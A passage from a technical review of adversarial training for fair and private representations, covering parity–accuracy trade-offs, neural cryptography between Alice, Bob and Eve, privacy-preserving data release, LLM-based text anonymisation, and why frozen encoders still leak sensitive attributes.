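| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

At a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the gap and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. The increase was small because the ordinary network already made many errors. The bound would require a much larger increase on a task that a network could otherwise solve almost perfectly.

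### The method, the criterion or the labels?

Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to every method that achieves parity, so it isn't an argument against adversarial training in particular. But their experiment suggests that adversarial training can lose more accuracy than the bound requires. Raising the adversary's weight from 5 to 50 increased the sum of the error rates by 0.065 and reduced the parity gap by only 0.004. The lowest possible sum also rose by 0.004, so the bound can't explain the rest of the increase. More likely, the encoder discarded information about income unnecessarily.

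Critics object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) warns that parity "may cripple the utility" of predictions, and discusses an alternative, accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates. Zhao and Gordon prove that hiding the group helps to equalise error rates if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar. In their experiment, however, the difference between the error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.106 at a weight of 5.

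A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds, and its positive predictions are equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect yes-or-no classifier can't have both properties when base rates differ. Zhang and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset show the conflict. Before they added the adversary, 73 per cent of the women and 75 per cent of the men whom the model classified as high earners were high earners. Afterwards, the figures were 51 and 78 per cent. An employer or lender who knew this would have reason to trust a positive prediction less when it concerned a woman.

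A defender of demographic parity can reply that the bound counts errors against recorded labels, which may be unfair. Madras and colleagues note that historical data contain patterns of earlier discrimination. Suppose 30 per cent of each group deserved promotion, but managers promoted 30 per cent of one group and only 10 per cent of the other. A predictor that identified exactly the deserving people would satisfy parity. Measured against the records, it would have an error rate of 0.2 in the second group, but each of those errors would correct a manager's unfair decision.

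This reply works when the label is a biased judgement of the quality that matters. It is weaker when the label records an event, such as a return to hospital, and the prediction determines who gets extra care. Forcing equal rates could then deny care to patients who need it. The data alone can't show which case applies, because the same base rates could come from biased records or from a real difference in need.

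### Comparisons with simpler methods

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, tested penalties that need no adversary. The simplest is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. Their own penalty compares the two groups' whole distributions of predictions. The table shows their results on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, alongside those of Zhao and Gordon's adversary at a weight of 5.

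| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: ordinary network | 85.6% | 16.5 |
| Liu and colleagues: penalty on the difference in averages | 82.4% | 1.3 |
| Liu and colleagues: penalty on whole distributions | 83.3% | 2.4 |
| Zhao and Gordon: ordinary network | 84.3% | 18.9 |
| Zhao and Gordon: network with adversary | 83.4% | 3.2 |

Both penalties left a smaller gap than the adversary, but they reduced accuracy by 3.2 and 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the adversary. The two ordinary networks already differ by 1.3 points, so these figures don't show which approach is better. Adversarial training is also hard to get right. Zhang and colleagues call it "often touchy" because poorly chosen settings make it diverge quickly.

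The penalty on averages more than doubled the gap in false negative rates, because it controls only each group's average score. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 1. The averages are equal, so the penalty is 0, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second. An adversary given the scores could easily tell these groups apart.

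*FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for choosing treatments, therefore trains against an adversary and also penalizes the covariance between each output and the sensitive attribute. For two groups, this covariance is the difference between the groups' average outputs multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. The penalty is meant to keep the averages close even if the adversarial training does not converge.

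Another approach adjusts a model's decisions after training. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the standard version, from Hardt and colleagues, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. In 79.2 per cent of the 11,088 comparisons in *Where to Intervene?* (2026), methods that adjust outputs had a better combined score for fairness and accuracy than methods applied during training. All the training data were synthetic, with noise added to protect individuals' privacy. The study found that methods applied during training were more fragile under the resulting distortions, so the result may not carry over to ordinary data. Separate thresholds also require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and they can't make a representation safe to pass on.

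In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) set an upper limit on the parity gap and trained each method 20 times on different samples. The method of Madras and colleagues could meet the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, even for the task used to choose its settings. It exceeded the limit more often when the new task was to predict the sensitive attribute. In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) had already raised the concern that such methods guarantee fairness only against users specified in advance.

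Luo and colleagues' own method keeps an adversary but adds a statistical test. After training the encoder, it trains a separate adversary on the representations and measures that adversary's parity gap on held-out records. It returns the encoder only if the upper end of a confidence interval for the gap is below the limit, and otherwise returns no solution. In the experiments, the method stayed within the limit at least 90 per cent of the time, as intended, and rarely failed to find a solution. The guarantee assumes that the separate adversary is the best possible one, which Luo and colleagues could only approximate with a trained network.

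## Can an adversary keep private information out of released data?

A fair representation is usually a list of numbers that only another program can use, but someone who publishes photographs, electricity readings or forum posts needs the output to keep its original form. The released record must be close enough to the original to be useful, but altered so that an observer can't infer a private attribute from it. During training, an adversary stands in for the observer, and the difference between the original and altered records is the task loss.

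### Removing surnames from photographs

Edwards and Storkey tried this by training a network to remove text from photographs of faces. They used 10,168 photographs, scaled down to 100 by 80 grey pixels, and printed text at a random position on half of the training images. The network trained on separate images, each marked only as containing text or not, because pairs showing the same photograph with and without text are hard to obtain. They used 200 paired photographs to choose settings, but none for training.

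The network outputs a whole image and is trained with two losses. The reconstruction error, with a weight of 1, keeps the output close to the input. The other loss, with a weight of 10, comes from an adversary that predicts whether the output contains text. Copying the text keeps the reconstruction error at zero but makes the adversary's prediction easy. A grey box over the text would also make it easy, because photographs without text have no such boxes. The network does best by filling the area with something that could pass for part of a face.

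Edwards and Storkey divided each photograph into patches of 5 by 5 pixels to avoid altering the parts without text. A small classifier estimates the probability that a patch contains text. If the probability is above 0.7, an autoencoder redraws the patch. Otherwise, the network copies the patch unchanged.

The resulting faces looked plausible, though zooming in revealed flaws. Edwards and Storkey show sample images and report that a network could no longer easily tell which photographs had contained text, but they give no error rate.

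Removing a printed surname doesn't make a photograph anonymous, because the face can still identify the person. Edwards and Storkey left attributes that affect the whole image, such as sex, for later work. *SensitiveNets* (Morales, Fierrez and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier methods for hiding sex in face photographs fooled people, but that the representations computed from those photographs still revealed it.

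### Alice, Bob and Eve

Abadi and Andersen studied a case in which one recipient should recover the hidden information and everyone else should not. They named their three neural networks Alice, Bob and Eve, after the traditional characters in cryptography. Alice receives a message of N random bits and a random key of the same length, and outputs a ciphertext of N numbers. Bob and Eve both receive the ciphertext and try to reconstruct the message, but only Bob also receives the key.

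This task has a perfect solution, the one-time pad, which flips each message bit whose key bit is 1. Any message could then have produced a given ciphertext with equal probability, so the ciphertext is useless without the key. Abadi and Andersen left this rule out of the networks to find out whether training alone would produce some form of encryption.

Eve's loss, L_Eve, is the average number of bits it gets wrong, and L_Bob is the same for Bob. The simplest loss for Alice and Bob together would be L_Bob − L_Eve, which rewards them for making Eve wrong about every bit. But if Eve answers 0100 whenever the message is 1011, it has effectively read the message, and flipping all its answers would make it right every time. Eve has learned nothing when it gets half the bits wrong. Abadi and Andersen therefore used

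L_Bob + (N/2 − L_Eve)² / (N/2)².

For 16-bit messages, the second term is 0 when Eve gets 8 bits wrong and 1 when it gets none or all 16 wrong. At 7 wrong bits the term is only 0.016, so it adds little to Alice and Bob's loss if Eve does slightly better than chance. As a result, Eve typically recovers a few more bits from the trained Alice and Bob than it would by random guessing. Losses that depended linearly on Eve's error did not give satisfactory results.

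Alice and Bob trained on one batch of messages, then Eve on two, which gave Eve a slight advantage. In one successful run, Alice and Bob first found a code that Bob could read, and Eve gradually learned to read it too. Around step 10,000, Alice and Bob began to reverse Eve's progress, and by about step 15,000 Bob was nearly always right and Eve was close to chance.

Six of twenty runs with 16-bit messages failed, either because Bob made too many errors or because Eve made too few. For each of the other fourteen, Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob and trained Eve from scratch five times. The retrained Eves got 6.1 bits wrong on average, ranging from 4.67 to 6.97. In ten of the twenty runs, Bob got at most 0.05 bits wrong and Eve at least 6, which Abadi and Andersen counted as success, though they call this standard somewhat arbitrary.

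An Eve that gets 6.1 of the 16 bits wrong guesses 62 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent against a one-time pad. Even the successful runs therefore produced weak ciphers, and Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that their approach gives much weaker guarantees than classical cryptography. The networks had still learned to use the key. In one run that the researchers examined, changing a single key bit substantially changed three to six of the sixteen numbers in the ciphertext.

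Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can read it. A fourth network turned Bob's secret into a public key that all the networks received. In most runs, a retrained Eve could read the messages nearly as well as Bob. In one run, the encryption withstood five retrained Eves, but after further training of Alice and Bob, Eve could read their messages. Abadi and Andersen think the networks had most likely found an obscure code by accident, since the networks' design was too limited to learn the arithmetic behind real public-key ciphers.

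### Hiding one of several correlated values

Another experiment by Abadi and Andersen comes closer to releasing useful data. Each record has four correlated numbers, A, B, C and D. Alice receives A, B and C, and publishes an estimate of D that should reveal nothing about C. Alice also publishes a ciphertext, which Bob combines with the key to estimate D more accurately. Eve receives both outputs and tries to estimate C.

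Eve is trained to minimise the squared error of its estimate of C. Alice and Bob are trained to minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors of Bob's and the public estimates of D and the size of the covariance between Eve's estimate of C and the true value. Early in training, Eve's error was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a "Blind Eve", which estimates C from its distribution alone, but this gap later fell to zero. The public estimate of D was only slightly less accurate than Bob's.

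This shows that the training defeated an adversary scored on squared error, but that is a limited kind of secrecy. Suppose C is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the output reveals its size but not its sign. The best estimate under squared error is still 0, as it was without the output, so Eve has no advantage over Blind Eve even though she can learn from the output that C is, say, either 5 or −5.

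### How the adversary's loss defines privacy

Researchers in information theory have studied which kind of privacy each loss function provides. Hamm's *Minimax Filter* (2016) uses the common template to train transformations called filters. In its experiments, the filters reduced the accuracy of identifying individuals to near chance without making the data much less useful.

Huang and colleagues, in their 2017 work on generative adversarial privacy, replaced the template's weight, λ, with a limit on how much the records may change:

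min over T, max over A, of −(adversary's expected loss), subject to average distortion ≤ D.

The distortion might be the share of yes-or-no answers that change, or the average squared change in a number. Training adds a penalty whenever the average distortion exceeds the limit D, and the penalty grows as training continues. The designer can then state how much distortion is acceptable instead of guessing the effect of a weight such as λ = 5.

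Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, extended the analysis to representations meant for tasks not known in advance. Both papers work out the best adversary for each loss function.

| Adversary's loss | Best adversary's answer | What the transformation limits |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The attribute's average value, given the output | How closely an observer can estimate a number |
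| 1 if wrong, 0 if right | The most probable value | How often an observer guesses correctly |
| Log loss | The true probability of each value | The mutual information between output and attribute |

A family of losses with one setting, α, connects the last two rows. If p is the probability given to the true answer, the loss is

α/(α − 1) × (1 − p^(1 − 1/α)).

For p = 0.25, this loss is 1 at α = 2 and approaches 0.75, the chance of being wrong, as α grows. As α approaches 1, it approaches the log loss, 1.386.

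These losses all concern a sensitive attribute chosen in advance. *Maximal Information Leakage based Privacy Preserving Data Disclosure Mechanisms* (2019) uses the same adversarial setup with a stricter measure of leakage. Huang and colleagues describe this measure as covering an observer who may try to guess any function of the private data.

### A yes-or-no example

Suppose a utility company wants to publish whether each household runs its heating at night, but keep private whether anyone there works night shifts. Half the households run their heating at night, and half have a night-shift worker. For 75 per cent of households, both are true or both are false. The transformation receives only the heating records and may change at most a share D of them.

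If it reverses each record with probability D, an observer who guesses that the private answer matches the published one is right with probability

0.75 × (1 − D) + 0.25 × D = 0.75 − 0.5D.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for D up to 0.5, no transformation of the heating record alone can do better within the limit. At D = 0.25, the observer is right 62.5 per cent of the time. At D = 0.5, the observer can only guess, but the published record is also useless. The transformations they trained against an adversary came within about three percentage points of the best possible result.

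Many rules reach the same optimum, but they don't protect people equally. The table compares two rules that change a quarter of the records. The first reverses each record with probability ¼. The second changes half of the "no" records to "yes" and leaves every "yes" unchanged.

| | Reverse a quarter at random | Change half of the "no" records |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's accuracy over all households | 62.5% | 62.5% |
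| Mutual information with the private attribute | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Observer's accuracy for households published as "no" | 62.5% | 75% |

The two rules rate equally when the adversary is scored on right and wrong guesses, but the first rates better when the adversary is scored on log loss. Under the second rule, a household published as "no" has no protection, because every such record is true.

### A case with bell-shaped data

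Huang and colleagues also trained transformations of a number whose distribution depends on a private attribute with two equally likely values, 0 and 1. The number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −3 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. If the number is released unchanged, an observer can identify the group from its sign alone 99.9 per cent of the time.

The transformation knows the group. It moves every number in both groups a distance β towards 0 and adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation γ. The average squared change is β² + γ², which must not exceed D. The best observer's accuracy is

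Φ((3 − β) / √(1 + γ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Some calculus gives the best shift as β = (1 + D)/3 for D between about 0.15 and 6.85. Above that, the best transformation spends all of D on the shift, until β reaches 3 and the two groups coincide.

| D | Learned shift | Best shift | Observer's accuracy, learned | Observer's accuracy, best | Observer's accuracy, noise only |
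|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 97.5% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 81.7% | 81.4% | 91.0% |
| 6 | 1.97 | 2.33 | 72.1% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 9 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 82.9% |

The observer in this table knows the data distribution and the transformation, so the accuracies don't depend on how well a particular adversary trained. The learned transformation is close to the best one on this data set, but on another of the four, the observer's accuracy was almost six percentage points above the minimum. The last column, calculated from another of their theorems, gives the observer's accuracy when the transformation isn't given the group and can only add noise. At D = 9, that accuracy is 83 per cent instead of 50 per cent. A company that wants to hide an attribute efficiently may therefore need to collect it.

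Kairouz and colleagues repeated the comparison with 32 numbers per person and came within about 0.7 percentage points of the optimum. *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Networks* (2017) also uses Gaussian data because the best release is known. These tests confirm that the training can find a known solution, but they are easier than editing photographs. Huang and colleagues' transformation has only four adjustable numbers, and the designers had already chosen a suitable form for it. For a network that edits photographs, nobody knows a suitable form in advance or the optimum to compare the result with.

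On the Adult census records, Kairouz and colleagues could only measure how well a classifier guessed sex. Its accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to 66, the share of men in the data, while accuracy at predicting high income fell from 84.5 to about 82. But as in the hospital example, accuracy no better than a blind guess doesn't rule out leakage. When they reduced the demographic parity gap to about zero, income accuracy was only about 79 per cent. Predicting a low income for everyone would score about 76, so much of the information useful for predicting income had been lost.

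### Differential privacy

Each of these methods protects against a modelled observer, defined by the information it receives, the attribute it predicts and its loss. Cai, Xiong and colleagues (2021) write in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, a survey of privacy and security applications, that researchers can use GANs to study such problems "without any pre-determined assumptions of opponents' capabilities". This overstates the case, because choosing the adversary's inputs, network and loss involves assumptions about its capabilities.

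Differential privacy makes no assumptions about the attacker. It requires that, for any two data sets that differ in one person's record, the probability of any output under one data set is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The local version, in which each person's record is altered separately, applies the same condition to any two original records.

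In the heating example, reversing each record with probability ¼ meets the local condition with ε = log 3, or about 1.10, because a published "yes" is three times as likely if the true record is "yes" (probability 0.75) as if it is "no" (0.25). Whatever an observer already knows about a household, the published record can multiply the odds of either answer by at most 3. The other rule fails for every ε, because a published "no" is possible only if the true record is "no".

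An adversarially trained transformation can leak private information to an observer who has related knowledge that the training adversary lacked. Suppose the transformation publishes only whether a husband and wife voted the same way, and each was equally likely to vote for either of two parties, independently of the other. An adversary that sees only this answer can't guess the husband's vote better than chance, so no leakage shows up in training. But a neighbour who knows how the wife voted can work out the husband's vote from the same answer. Adding noise to satisfy differential privacy would limit what even this neighbour learns.

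Protecting data against a modelled observer can preserve more detail than protecting it against everything. At D = 9 in the bell-curve example, the best transformation shifts the numbers without adding noise. It hides a person's group completely and preserves exactly how far that person is from the group's average. Differential privacy would require noise that blurs this harmless detail too. But anyone who knows a person's group can undo the shift and recover the original number.

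Huang and colleagues argue that differential privacy often reduces the usefulness of data too much. For example, estimating how common each of many categories is under local differential privacy requires a number of people that grows in proportion to the number of categories. They say that impossibility results have made differential privacy "practically impossible" to deploy with a reasonable ε, and cite criticism of the large values that Apple used. This claim is too general, since a count of a million people needs only negligible noise, about ±1, to reach ε = 1. The objection is much stronger for individual records, which are not combined with other people's data. Edwards and Storkey make the milder point that such strict protection is not always necessary.

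*Minimax Filter* combines filtering with differential privacy by adding noise to the filter. The filter suppresses the chosen attribute, and a small amount of noise gives a formal but limited guarantee against other observers. The combination seems better for data released to the public, where nobody can list the observers or what they know. A filter alone is easier to justify when a contract specifies the recipient and the attribute to hide.

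### Language models as the adversary

In free text, almost any phrase can reveal something. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote about walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. A tool that masks names and addresses would find nothing to remove in this comment, but the phrase refers to the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, which took place in Glendale.

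Their method uses one language model as the adversary and another as the anonymiser:

1. The adversary reads the text and infers attributes such as the writer's age, sex, location and income.
2. The anonymiser receives these inferences and rewrites the parts of the text that support them.
3. The adversary reads the new text, and the process repeats until it can infer nothing or a set number of rounds has passed.

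Neither model's parameters change, so this isn't adversarial training in the usual sense. The anonymiser receives the adversary's feedback as text, whereas an encoder would receive a gradient.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 profiles of Reddit users, with GPT-4 in both roles, and then had GPT-4 try to infer the attributes from the final text. They compared the method with Microsoft's Azure anonymiser, which finds and masks specific kinds of personal information.

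| Text | Attributes inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| After Azure | 66.3% |
| After three rounds | 45.3% |
| After five rounds | 41.6% |

Even after five rounds, the text scored higher than Azure's for usefulness, a measure that combines readability with similarity to the original. The 50 participants in a study also rated the rewritten texts more readable, at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for Azure's.

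Staab and colleagues isolated the adversary's contribution by asking GPT-4 to anonymise the same texts repeatedly without feedback. After five rounds, the final observer's accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than with feedback. Two rounds with the adversary gave better privacy and usefulness than five without it. The five-round comparison changes only the feedback, so it is good evidence that the adversary helps.

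Not all of the remaining 41.6 per cent is leakage. After three rounds, the observer could identify the writer's city in only 1.3 per cent of cases but the country in 46.1 per cent, and a guess of a common country is often right. In one example, the anonymiser removed every mention of the writer's sex, but the observer still guessed it correctly because the writer discussed lipstick. GPT-4's certainty in its correct guesses also fell after anonymisation. Comparing these results with guesses made without the text would show how much information remained.

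Testing against the same model that guided the rewriting could make the method look better than it is, so Staab and colleagues also tried other models as the final observer and judged the main results representative. They acknowledge that success against GPT-4 doesn't guarantee protection against a stronger model or someone with background knowledge. They argue that better models will also be better anonymisers, but this helps only with new text, since a comment posted today will still be available to later models.

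*Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes this loop as the prevailing approach to text anonymisation, but warns that it can ruin the text's usefulness when the models are small. This matters because people can run small models on their own computers, whereas using a commercial model means sending the private text to another company. The paper also discusses an earlier method, IncogniText, which adds false clues so that observers guess wrongly. The false values need to be random, because if a method always switched the writer's sex, an observer who knew this could reverse every guess, as Eve could when it got every bit wrong.

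Work in 2026 has refined the feedback given to the anonymiser and the choice of what to hide. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the anonymiser also receives a list of revealing words and the adversary's step-by-step reasoning. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) aims to remove only clues that the writer's purpose doesn't require. It measures leakage by running the same inference prompts on the text before and after anonymisation.

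*GRASP* (2026) returns to training, adapting one small language model to rewrite the text, infer private attributes from the result and judge how much of the meaning remains. The text therefore never has to leave the user's computer. But combining the roles means that if the model doesn't connect "left shark" with a place, it will neither report the clue as the adversary nor remove it as the anonymiser, and only a separate observer could expose the failure.

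## Why can a new classifier recover information that the adversary could not?

When Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob and trained new Eves, the new Eves still guessed more than half the bits correctly. The same test often shows a wider gap for text encoders. The adversary does no better than chance by the end of training, but a new attacker of the same design, trained on the frozen encoder's outputs, predicts the sensitive attribute well above chance.

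### The experiment on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on two tasks, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative, judged by its emojis, and predicting whether it mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis or user names that revealed the labels. The sensitive attributes were race, gender and age, each reduced to two values. The race labels came from an automatic estimate based on location and word choice, so they largely reflect dialect.

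The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers after each word. The final list of 300 numbers is the representation. It went to a predictor directly and to an adversary through a gradient reversal layer, as in DANN. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. They balanced all the data, so a blind guess is right 50 per cent of the time.

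In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0 per cent accuracy after 50 passes through the data, while the attacker reached 56.0 per cent. With 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7 per cent. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for each pair of task and attribute.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with adversary | Task accuracy without and with adversary |
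|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, cutting the attacker's advantage over chance by 59 per cent in the first row but by only 16 per cent for gender.

Some tweets leaked far more than others, although overall accuracy was only 56 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times with different random starting parameters. At least nine of the ten attackers made the same prediction for 946 of the 10,000 test tweets, and that prediction was correct for 776 of them, or 82 per cent.

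The encoder might have removed race from the training tweets without learning to remove it from others. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90 per cent of the training tweets and tested them on the rest. Across the four pairs, accuracy ranged from 58.1 to 64.3 per cent, so the encoder had not fully removed the attributes from the training tweets either.

Subramanian, Lample and colleagues found a much larger gap in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018), where they trained an encoder to hide whether a text was positive or negative. Their attacker also had the same design as the adversary.

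| Weight on the adversary | Adversary's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At a weight of 0, the encoder isn't trained against the adversary, and the attacker is only about 4 points ahead of the adversary. At 0.1, the attacker is 37 points ahead, so most of the gap comes from training the encoder against the adversary. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018) also reports that it is often easy to fool the discriminator in this kind of work.

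### The adversary lags behind a moving encoder

An attacker learns to predict the hidden information from the output of a fixed encoder, while an adversary has to learn from an encoder that changes after every step. For example, suppose the encoder stores a hidden bit b, equally likely to be +1 or −1, as the number r = θb. The adversary has one parameter, ψ, and guesses that b is the sign of ψr. It is always right if θ and ψ have the same sign, and always wrong if they have opposite signs.

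| Stage | Sign of θ | Sign of ψ | Adversary's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy if training stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary reads the bit | + | + | 100% | 100% |
| The encoder flips the sign | − | + | 0% | 100% |
| The adversary relearns | − | − | 100% | 100% |
| The encoder flips it back | + | − | 0% | 100% |

Near zero, this is the game V = xy again. With very small steps, θ and ψ move in a circle and spend a quarter of each lap in each stage, so the adversary's accuracy averages 50 per cent. But the representation contains the bit except at the two instants in each lap when θ is exactly 0, so an attacker only has to learn which sign means +1.

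The log loss can expose this kind of lag. If an adversary's loss on a balanced attribute keeps rising above 0.693 during training, the adversary is making confident errors, which suggests that the encoder has changed since the adversary last adapted to it.

If lag were the main problem, giving the adversary more time should help. Elazar and Goldberg tried training it for a while before letting its gradient reach the encoder, and also tried resetting its parameters at intervals. Neither improved on their other methods.

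An experiment on pairs of sentences gives stronger evidence that lag is not the whole explanation. In natural language inference, a network decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a widely used data set, the second sentence alone often reveals the answer; for example, "nobody" usually signals a contradiction. In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) trained the encoder to remove such clues, using an adversary that predicted the answer from the second sentence's representation. Always guessing the most common answer is right about 34 per cent of the time.

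With one adversary and a representation of 2,048 numbers, the best attacker reached 62 per cent. Stacey and colleagues also trained a separate classifier during the adversarial training, without letting it influence the encoder. It reached 58 per cent, even though falling behind the changing encoder would have held it back too. Most of the leak must therefore have a cause other than lag. The encoder had probably learned to defeat one particular adversary without removing the information.

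### The adversary belongs to a limited class

Suppose a representation contains two numbers, u and v. The encoder sets u to +1 or −1 according to some fact that is true of half the people in each group. It then sets v to u for people in group 1 and to −u for people in group 0. Neither number reveals the group by itself, but their product is always +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0.

A linear adversary, which computes a probability from a weighted sum of u and v, minimizes its log loss by outputting ½ for everyone. But a network with a hidden layer can learn the product of u and v and use it to identify every person's group. This encoder could therefore remain stable when trained against a linear adversary, much as a GAN can settle on a generator whose faults a small discriminator can't detect.

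Stacey and colleagues found a similar effect with representations of 512 numbers and five adversaries.

| Adversaries used in training | Linear attackers | Non-linear attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 44% | 66% |
| Non-linear | 55% | 60% |

Linear attackers reached 65 per cent on an encoder trained without any adversary. Training against linear adversaries therefore made the clues much harder for linear attackers to recover, but non-linear attackers could still recover them. Non-linear adversaries protected better against non-linear attackers but worse against linear ones. Stacey and colleagues suggest that more adversaries may be needed when the adversaries are non-linear.

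A limited class can't explain the gaps in the two earlier experiments, where the attacker had the same architecture as the adversary.

Even when a clean encoder exists, training may produce one that leaks the information it was meant to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give the example of an encoder that combines a profession feature and a gender feature into one number. The clean version uses only the profession feature, while the mixed version also includes some of the gender feature. With either version, a linear adversary guesses gender correctly 50 per cent of the time and a predictor gets every profession right. But the mixed version separates the professions by a wider margin, so training moves towards it. They prove that this can happen when gender and profession are correlated among the hardest examples.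 The proof assumes linear layers on top of fixed features that already separate gender from profession.

### Training stops away from a saddle point

At a saddle point, a new classifier from the same model class as the adversary, trained on the same data, couldn't achieve a lower log loss than the adversary. The gap that Elazar and Goldberg measured is good evidence that their training had not reached a saddle point.

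The result can then depend on when training stops. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted the language model Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital notes. They wanted to stop anyone inferring the patient's recorded race from one of the model's internal representations, the list of numbers computed at the last position before the summary begins. A system might store this list for searching or monitoring. The test data had five equally common race categories, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

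After 1,200 training steps, a linear attacker identified race 20.3 per cent of the time and a small neural network 20.6 per cent. After 2,000 steps, they scored 22.7 and 22.8, about the same as for a model trained without an adversary (23.0 and 21.9). Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the increase is only slightly larger than chance could produce. The list also revealed little about race to begin with, so this is a mild test of the method.

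A different representation from the same model leaked much more. When Liu and colleagues averaged the numbers over all positions in the notes, the linear attacker identified race about 32 per cent of the time. They then trained a stronger adversary directly on this average, but even the version that leaked least let an attacker identify race 30.8 per cent of the time. A classifier also identified race from the model's summaries 29.9 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 29.8 per cent for summaries written by people.

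### Weak gradients let the encoder hide information

The encoder learns what to remove only through the adversary's gradient. In the sign-flip example, the slope of the adversary's log loss with respect to r is the size of ψ times the probability the adversary gives to the wrong answer. If ψ is 0.01, the slope is about 0.005. An adversary that predicts ½ for every input therefore gives the encoder almost no gradient, however clearly r reveals the bit.

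But the task loss often rewards keeping the information. An encoder can then lower both losses by moving the information to a part of the representation that the adversary doesn't use, much as CycleGAN hid photographs in faint patterns. Larger representations leave more room for this. When Stacey and colleagues trained against a single adversary, their best attacker reached 44 per cent on representations of 256 numbers, 52 per cent on 512 and 62 per cent on 2,048.

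Training may also adjust some parts of the encoder too little. Elazar and Goldberg found that tweets contained rarer words when attackers consistently identified the writer's race than when attackers were evenly split. They suggest that rare words receive too few updates to lose their association with a group. But this probably explains only a small part of the leak, because most of it came from the LSTM. Attackers reached 59.3 per cent accuracy when the word embeddings of a leaky encoder were combined with the LSTM of a better-protected one, and 67.8 per cent when the leaky encoder supplied the LSTM instead.

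In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier could recover much of the information in the sentence-pair task from the output of an encoder with random parameters. The classifier reached 63.3 per cent accuracy, against 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. The word embeddings came from earlier training on other text, and the adversarial training didn't change them, so some of the clues came from a part of the system that the adversary's gradient couldn't affect.

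### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways. The table gives the attacker's accuracy with the best setting for each. These settings were chosen after seeing the results, so the table makes the methods look somewhat more effective than they are.

| Hidden attribute | Standard adversary | Best larger adversary | Best change of weight | Five adversaries |
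|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (sentiment task) | 56.0% | 56.2% | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Gender | 58.5% | 55.4% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Age | 57.3% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 55.7% |

Giving the adversary more capacity didn't reliably help. After training with an adversary of 5,000 hidden units, the attacker predicted age with 60.2 per cent accuracy, slightly higher than with no adversary. With an adversarial weight of 5, the sentiment predictor never rose above chance, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task.

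Using several adversaries was the most consistent improvement, which fits the idea that an encoder learns to defeat one specific adversary. Adversaries that start from different random parameters may use the representation in different ways, so one way of hiding information is less likely to work against all of them. In the sentence-pair task, increasing the number of adversaries from 1 to 20 reduced the best attacker's accuracy on representations of 2,048 numbers from 62 to 53 per cent, still far above 34 per cent.

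### How to audit an encoder

A sound audit tests the frozen encoder without relying on the adversary's score:

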